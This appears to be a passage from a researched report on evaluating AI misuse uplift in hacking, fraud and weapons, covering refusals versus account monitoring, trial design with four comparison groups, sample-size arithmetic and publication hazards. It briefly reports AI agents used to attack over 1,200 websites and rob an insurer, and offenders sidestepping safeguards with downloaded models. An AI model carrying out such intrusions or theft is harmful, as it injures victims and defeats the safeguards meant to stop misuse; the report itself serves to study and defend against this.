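Safeguards did little to hinder most of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology study, or the two clear beginners among the real intruders. In hacking and fraud, a lack of information often wasn't the obstacle. A filter that screens for dangerous knowledge won't flag a friendly message from one of Squire's fake furniture sellers, because the message contains no such knowledge.

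Refusals therefore seem best suited to weapons, while monitoring accounts and patterns of use should do more against hacking and fraud. When an intruder attacked more than 1,200 websites in October, any one attempt might have passed for a security test, but attempts against so many unrelated companies would be much harder to explain. Closing an account can still come too late, as it did for the insurer that BabidiGhost's agent robbed.

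Neither approach works against someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer. The best downloadable models are only months behind the leading closed models at hacking, so an offender who can't get past a company's safeguards may not have to wait long for a comparable model without them.

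## How should a misuse evaluation measure uplift?

A misuse evaluation should find the step of a crime where people get stuck, then compare how much they benefit from AI advice on that step and from an AI agent doing it for them. Most published evaluations test only advice or only an agent, so few can show which makes offenders more successful. A company needs that comparison to choose between refusing questions and restricting actions.

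The literature on how to run such studies is new. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of this kind or were running them in mid-2025. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Several of the problems the interviewees described, and some of their remedies, are discussed below.

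### Finding the step that stops people

Evaluators should first write the crime script with people who know the crime from practice, such as detectives, former offenders and victims. They should then estimate how often people fail at each step without AI. Case records and interviews help, but relying on expert opinion alone is risky, since virologists overestimated Active Site's novices.

Researchers can check such estimates with a pilot in which nobody uses AI, but a very small pilot can mislead them too. If one novice in twenty can pass a step, a pilot with 20 novices has a 36% chance of producing no successes, and the researchers might conclude that the step is impossible for novices.

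Later steps are hard to study because few people reach them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends dividing the task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. Researchers give every participant a correct starting point for each segment, so everyone attempts the later steps. They can then estimate the chance of passing each step once the earlier ones have succeeded, which the step model requires.

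Testing each segment separately can also miss delayed errors. If an AI gives bad advice at step one and the damage appears only at step four, the researchers will have replaced the faulty work before anyone notices. Some participants should therefore attempt the whole sequence. If their success rate is far from the product of the success rates for the separate steps, the steps depend on one another and the product isn't a reliable estimate of overall success.

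Aguirre and colleagues advise focusing measurement on bottleneck tasks, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks. An evaluation should assign most participants to these tasks. It should also assign a few to the neighbouring steps, because once AI removes one bottleneck, the next one limits how many attempts succeed.

### Four groups

Researchers then assign people at random to four groups, all facing the same task.

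| Group | What its members can use |
|---|---|
| Internet | Ordinary websites, videos and search, without AI |
| Realistic alternative | The internet, plus ready-made tools, hired help or a mentor |
| Chatbot | The internet, plus an AI that answers but does not act |
| Agent | The internet, plus the same AI connected to tools |

Most trials compare only a group using the internet with a group using an AI agent. A group with the best help available without AI also matters, because for many crimes that help is much better than a search engine. If people using the agent do much better than the internet group but only as well as this group, the agent is a substitute for something offenders could already buy.

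Researchers can simulate the alternative without dealing with criminals. They might give participants play money and a catalogue of sellers offering harmless tools and services at realistic prices, including a few who take the money and deliver nothing. A staff member can play the hired helper or mentor, following written rules so that everyone gets the same help. The result applies to offenders who can find such help. For those a mentor would turn away, the internet group is still the right comparison.

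The chatbot and agent groups should have the same model, safeguards, computer and permitted commands. The only difference should be that people in the chatbot group carry out the steps themselves. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends giving people without AI the same workspace with the AI features switched off, since the benefit of a better interface could otherwise be mistaken for the benefit of the AI's advice.

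Keeping AI out of the first two groups takes effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that people in the comparison group may use a chatbot after hours. Hong and colleagues blocked AI websites and AI search summaries during Active Site's trial, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional AI use. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest letting participants admit to cheating at the end of a study without penalty.

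A trial with the wrong baseline may measure something other than what its readers expect. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with help from either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, a rival model. This comparison is evidence about whether releasing Beam would add to an existing danger, but it can't show how much either model helps. If both models had doubled what novices could do, the trial would have found no difference between them.

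### Separating better models from more action

Comparing last year's chatbot with this year's agent changes both the model and whether it can act for the user, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The RAND studies had this problem. An evaluation can avoid it by running both the chatbot and agent groups with an older and a newer model, making six groups in all. The completion rates below are invented.

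| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 10% | 20% |
| Agent | 30% | 70% |

RAND compared the top left of this table with the bottom right, a gap of 60 percentage points here. Letting the AI act adds 20 points with the older model and 50 with the newer one. Improving the model adds 10 points if it only gives advice and 40 if it acts. So there is no single correct way to split the 60 points between the two causes, because the upgrade gets credit for 10 points if it is counted first and 40 if it is counted second. Researchers should report all four figures.

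Tang and colleagues came close to this design at the university hacking contest, where the same three models served as assistants and as agents on new challenges. But players chose which model to consult and how much to use it. Random assignment would show more clearly what each combination adds.

The models also have to stay the same throughout the trial. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that a model began refusing far more requests after an unannounced update. If that happens during a trial, early and late participants get different help. AI companies could guarantee researchers versions that don't change. A downloaded model works well as the older one, because nobody else can change or withdraw the researchers' copy.

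### Whose uplift?

An average over all participants can hide a large effect on the people who matter most. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), whose authors mostly work or have worked at Amazon, sets a minimum and a maximum level of expertise for its novices. For the chemical part of the study, participants needed at least one completed college course in chemistry or a related subject but could not have finished a degree in one. Specific rules like these, unlike the word "novice" alone, let other researchers recruit comparable people.

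A full evaluation would also recruit people with general technical training and people who already do this kind of work legally. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues for reporting each group separately. Lone attackers may gain information they still can't act on, while an organised group can pool its members' skills to use the same information. Insiders can bypass the checks that stop outsiders.

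An evaluation should measure participants' skill with AI separately from their knowledge of the subject. At the hacking contest, beginners who had often used AI on security problems did much better than other beginners. The trial guidelines recommend testing people on both the subject and AI beforehand, then randomising within each level so that the groups start out similar. One of the experts in Paskov and colleagues' study thought that a newcomer to AI might get little help from it today but succeed after six months of learning to use it. A company that wants to know how much its model will help people a year after release should therefore give some participants much longer training than Active Site's four hours.

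To measure uplift for unskilled people, an evaluation needs to recruit them rather than describe them to a model. In AISI's fraud study, Mai and colleagues wrote versions of their questions for three kinds of offender, from a lone person without technical skills to an organised group. Scores varied very little between kinds of offender but a lot between models. That isn't surprising, because the questions were scripted, so an unskilled person's misunderstanding of the answers couldn't affect the scores.

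No trial can recruit people who want to commit the crime. Paying participants for success replaces some of that motivation, but it also gives the internet group a reason to cheat.

### What to record

The main outcome should be whether each person completes the limiting step, or the whole sequence, as judged by someone who doesn't know which group the work came from. Researchers should also record the furthest step each person reached, the hours they worked and the money they spent, including fees for the AI. The times must include people who didn't finish, because times for finishers alone can understate how much the AI helped, as RAND's may have done.

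When an evaluation tests an agent, the number and kind of human interventions matter a great deal. Anyone can restart a frozen program, but it takes knowledge to tell an agent that its whole approach is wrong, so a result that depended on such advice is weak evidence of what novices could do. A second expert can read the logs and judge which interventions a novice could have made.

Mistakes that people don't notice need similar treatment. In the Los Alamos pilot, an early version of the chatbot kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. This was confusing, but volunteers could see that the advice was wrong. Active Site's participants had no such clue when a model recommended the wrong DNA. Researchers can ask people after each step whether they think it worked, then compare their answers with the measured result.

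Finally, the evaluation should measure how many attempts one person can make. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone advised by a chatbot makes two attempts a day and succeeds in 30% of them, while someone with an agent makes 40 and succeeds in 10%. The chatbot user's success rate is three times as high, but the agent user averages four successes a day, compared with 0.6 for the chatbot user. Researchers can test this by giving people a batch of similar targets and a fixed number of hours.

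### When progress misleads

People who get further through a crime with AI haven't necessarily become more dangerous. If 100 people attempt a crime without AI, 20 might reach the last step and five might finish. With AI, 60 might reach the last step, but the number of completed crimes would stay at five if only the same five people had the skill that step requires.

In the Los Alamos pilot, ten laboratory employees with no biology experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Seven of the ten passed every daily check, but when the researchers tested the final samples, two of those seven, one from each group, had not produced the protein.

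The pilot also shows that the result can depend heavily on how many attempts researchers count. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI passed all the daily checks, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Experts briefly helped people who were stuck, so the later totals reflect more than the effect of AI, and groups of five are too small to prove much. But if offenders can easily try again, a trial that allows only one attempt would overstate what AI adds.

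Intermediate progress is worth measuring even when hardly anyone finishes. It shows where people stop, which is the next place to test. It can also give early warning, because if AI helps most people reach the last step, a modest improvement in the next model could let many of them finish. If the researchers in the trial discussed earlier had recorded only completions, they would have reported no effect.

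### Why rare successes need so many people

Suppose that 5% of people complete a task without AI and 10% complete it with AI. A doubling like this could matter a lot for a serious crime. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, the formula becomes 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. On average, about 22 people would finish in one group and 43 in the other. With 77 people per group, about the size of Active Site's trial, those averages would fall to about four and eight, and the trial would detect the doubling only about one time in five.

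Six groups of 430 make nearly 2,600 people, and running all six at each of three skill levels takes about 7,700. Testing whether acting helps more with a newer model takes a larger sample, because it compares two uncertain differences. According to the trial guidelines, such a test needs about four times as many people as a simple comparison.

Methodologists disagree about whether to guard more against false alarms or misses. The guidelines would call a new effect established only if a result so extreme had less than a 0.5% chance, instead of 5%, of occurring without any real effect. That would raise the number per group to about 730. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* keeps the 5% level but asks for 95% power, arguing that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. That takes about 715 per group. The 0.5% level suits a scientist claiming a discovery, but the argument for higher power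 is stronger when the decision is about safeguards. A false alarm leads to some unnecessary precautions, which a company can later relax, while a miss may leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

The same paper suggests planning a trial around the smallest effect that would cause concern, and gives a fivefold rise as an example. A trial needs about 80 people per group to have 95% power to detect a rise from 5% to 25%. But a trial of that size would usually miss a doubling, which may be too large to ignore if many people attempt the crime.

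Some effects are much larger. If RAND's challenges are typical, an agent might raise a novice's success rate from 10% to 80%, and a trial with around ten people in each group would probably detect that. Trials need thousands of participants mainly to measure modest effects on rare successes, as in Active Site's work. Researchers could therefore start with a small trial of agents and run a large one only if the results are unclear.

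A trial that finds no significant difference doesn't show that AI made no difference, though people tend to describe it that way. Before the trial, researchers should name the largest effect they would regard as harmless, and afterwards check whether the whole plausible range of effects lies below it. Active Site's trial, for example, could not rule out a doubling.

### Getting by with fewer people

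Researchers can partly address this by pooling the results of several tasks in a single statistical model, as Hong and colleagues did, so that the estimate for each task draws some information from the others. This works well if AI helps about equally with all of them. If it helps people grow cells but misleads them about DNA, the average describes neither task, so the analysis should allow the effect to vary and the researchers should choose the model before seeing the results. Pooling across studies would also help, but only if they record the same outcomes in the same way.

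Easier tasks also reduce the number of participants needed. If 20% of people succeed without AI and 40% succeed with it, about 80 people per group are enough. The Los Alamos researchers would prefer a task that almost nobody can complete unaided, because AI has little room to help with a task that most people can already manage. Their own task turned out to be too easy. A reasonable compromise is a task that perhaps one unaided person in five or ten can finish.

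An easier task may have a different limiting step from the crime it represents. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes scoring tasks on features such as the expertise and tools they require, then checking whether results on one harmless task predict results on similar ones. It suggests that the prediction should account for at least a quarter of the variation in performance. That standard could leave three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody can check the prediction on the serious crime that the evaluation is meant to represent.

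Testing each person twice also reduces the number of participants needed, because people serve as their own comparison. Some of Gupta and colleagues' participants wrote an attack plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second. Others used AI from the start, which let the researchers distinguish help with creating a plan from help with improving one. But nobody revised a plan without AI, so some of the improvement on the second day could have come from having more time. To check for this, a comparison group should also return on the second day and revise their plans without AI.

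The cheapest option is to run AI agents without human participants. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested eight leading models this way on practical molecular biology tasks, including one using a laboratory robot, and collected 175 hours of work by human experts for comparison. The agents matched or beat the experts, and the researchers checked one of the tasks in a real laboratory. Such runs can also show whether people in a trial added anything to what the model would have done alone.

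When an agent is tested without human help, success is more informative than failure. If it completes a step from a goal that any novice could type, lack of skill probably wouldn't stop a novice from using it to complete that step. A failed run, however, might have succeeded with one sentence from someone experienced. Thirty successes in thirty runs of the same task would show with 95% confidence that the agent's success rate on that task is above 90%, but wouldn't show how well it does on other tasks. Running it once on each of thirty different networks would therefore be a far better test than running it thirty times on one.

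### Hacking, fraud and weapons

The groups stay the same in each field, but the setting and the main outcome have to change.

| | Hacking | Fraud | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulated company networks with active defenders | Conversations with adults who agreed beforehand to receive simulated scams | Harmless physical tasks that need similar skills |
| Realistic alternative | Public tools and a simulated hacking service | Scripts, translation software and hired chat workers | A technician who demonstrates techniques |
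| What the agent does | Attacks the network | Holds the conversations | Plans the work and runs automated equipment |
| Main outcome | Reaching the goal before defenders remove the intruder | Study money withdrawn per dollar of labour and AI fees | A finished product that meets a measured standard |
| Separate test | Turning stolen data into money | Getting transfers past a mock bank | Obtaining controlled materials unnoticed |

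Sperisen and colleagues warn that the results of a hacking test depend on how good the defenders are, so each team of defenders should face intruders from all the groups, without knowing which group each intruder is from. When defenders remove an intruder, its later attempts should be harder. Researchers could then see whether an agent still has an advantage from retrying quickly. Defenders should use AI in some of the runs, as many real defenders do.

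A fraud trial needs two sets of volunteers, one to play the fraudsters and one to receive their messages. The recipients could agree to receive some deceptive offers over several weeks, without knowing when. If the researchers give them money that they can keep, they lose some of it when they fall for a scam. The recipients should also get genuine offers worth accepting, or they could protect themselves by refusing everything. Researchers would have to exclude people whom the deception might distress, and explain everything afterwards.

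The evaluation should assume a range of labour costs, because the scam compounds use captives. If a conversation takes three hours, an AI that does it for $5 saves money compared with a worker who costs $30 at $10 an hour, but not compared with a captive who costs $3 at $1 an hour. To test the last step, withdrawing the money, the evaluation can use a mock bank that blocks suspicious transfers and limits how much each receiving account handles. If the agent group persuades ten times as many people but can't withdraw any more money, the accounts are limiting how much it makes.

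In CBRN evaluations, the physical tasks should cover only the hands-on work. Getting the materials should be tested separately on paper, without anyone contacting a real supplier. Participants explain what they would do, and people who have worked for regulators or suppliers estimate whether anyone would notice. Gupta and colleagues assessed whole plans in a similar way, with one panel of experts grading the science and another estimating the chance that the security forces would intervene at each stage.

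Their results also show why each step needs a separate estimate. They tested planning for all four kinds of weapon and confirmed material uplift only for radiological ones, where supplies are probably a bigger obstacle than plans. A combined score would have hidden that problem because a reader couldn't tell which step the AI had improved.

### Cost, hazard and results that go out of date

Active Site's trial cost about $12,400 per participant. A trial with 2,600 people would almost certainly cost less than the roughly $32 million this rate implies, because METR reports that most of Active Site's costs were fixed. METR also puts the total cost of Active Site's trial in the same range as that of a leading set of biology test questions, which cost $2.9 million. METR considers skilled staff scarcer than money and suggests that AI companies pool their contributions or that government institutes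 run the trials. Paskov and colleagues mention a cheaper method, letting AI agents stand in for participants while researchers look for faults in the task. Agents don't behave like people, so this can improve a trial but not replace it.

The ethical objection is that a trial might teach people to commit crimes. Harmless tasks reduce this risk but don't remove it, since someone who learns to grow cells or break into a practice network keeps the skill. Researchers can choose skills that ordinary courses already teach, and have an independent ethics board approve the work. The Los Alamos researchers add that a task has to stay safe when people make likely beginner mistakes, including mixing things they shouldn't.

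Publishing the results creates a different hazard, because a detailed account of where AI helped most would be useful to an offender. A study like Gupta and colleagues' also produces attack plans that somebody has to protect. Active Site asked a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to assess the risks before it published. But too much secrecy makes results impossible to judge. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that companies often don't report whether participants had a day or a week. Evaluators can nearly always publish the number of participants, the baseline, the time allowed and the size of the effect, while approved reviewers examine the rest.

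Outdated results are a harder problem, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and a good laboratory trial takes months. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year with quicker tests in between, or running a continuous trial that recruits new people as new models appear. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests using past trials to work out how scores on standard tests relate to uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. With so few trials to learn from, such predictions would be rough, and they would be least reliable for a model that could do something its predecessors couldn't, such as carrying out tasks it could previously only advise on.

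The comparison groups go out of date too. Internet users in 2027 may have better tools and more experience with AI than those in 2025, so each new trial needs at least a small internet group of its own. Keeping some tasks and one old model the same across trials would help researchers distinguish improvements in AI from improvements in people's skill at using it.

METR's timetable also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial has a worrying result. The company can do this when people use the model through its own service. But nobody can recall a model that the public has already downloaded, so the trial of a downloadable model has to come before its release.
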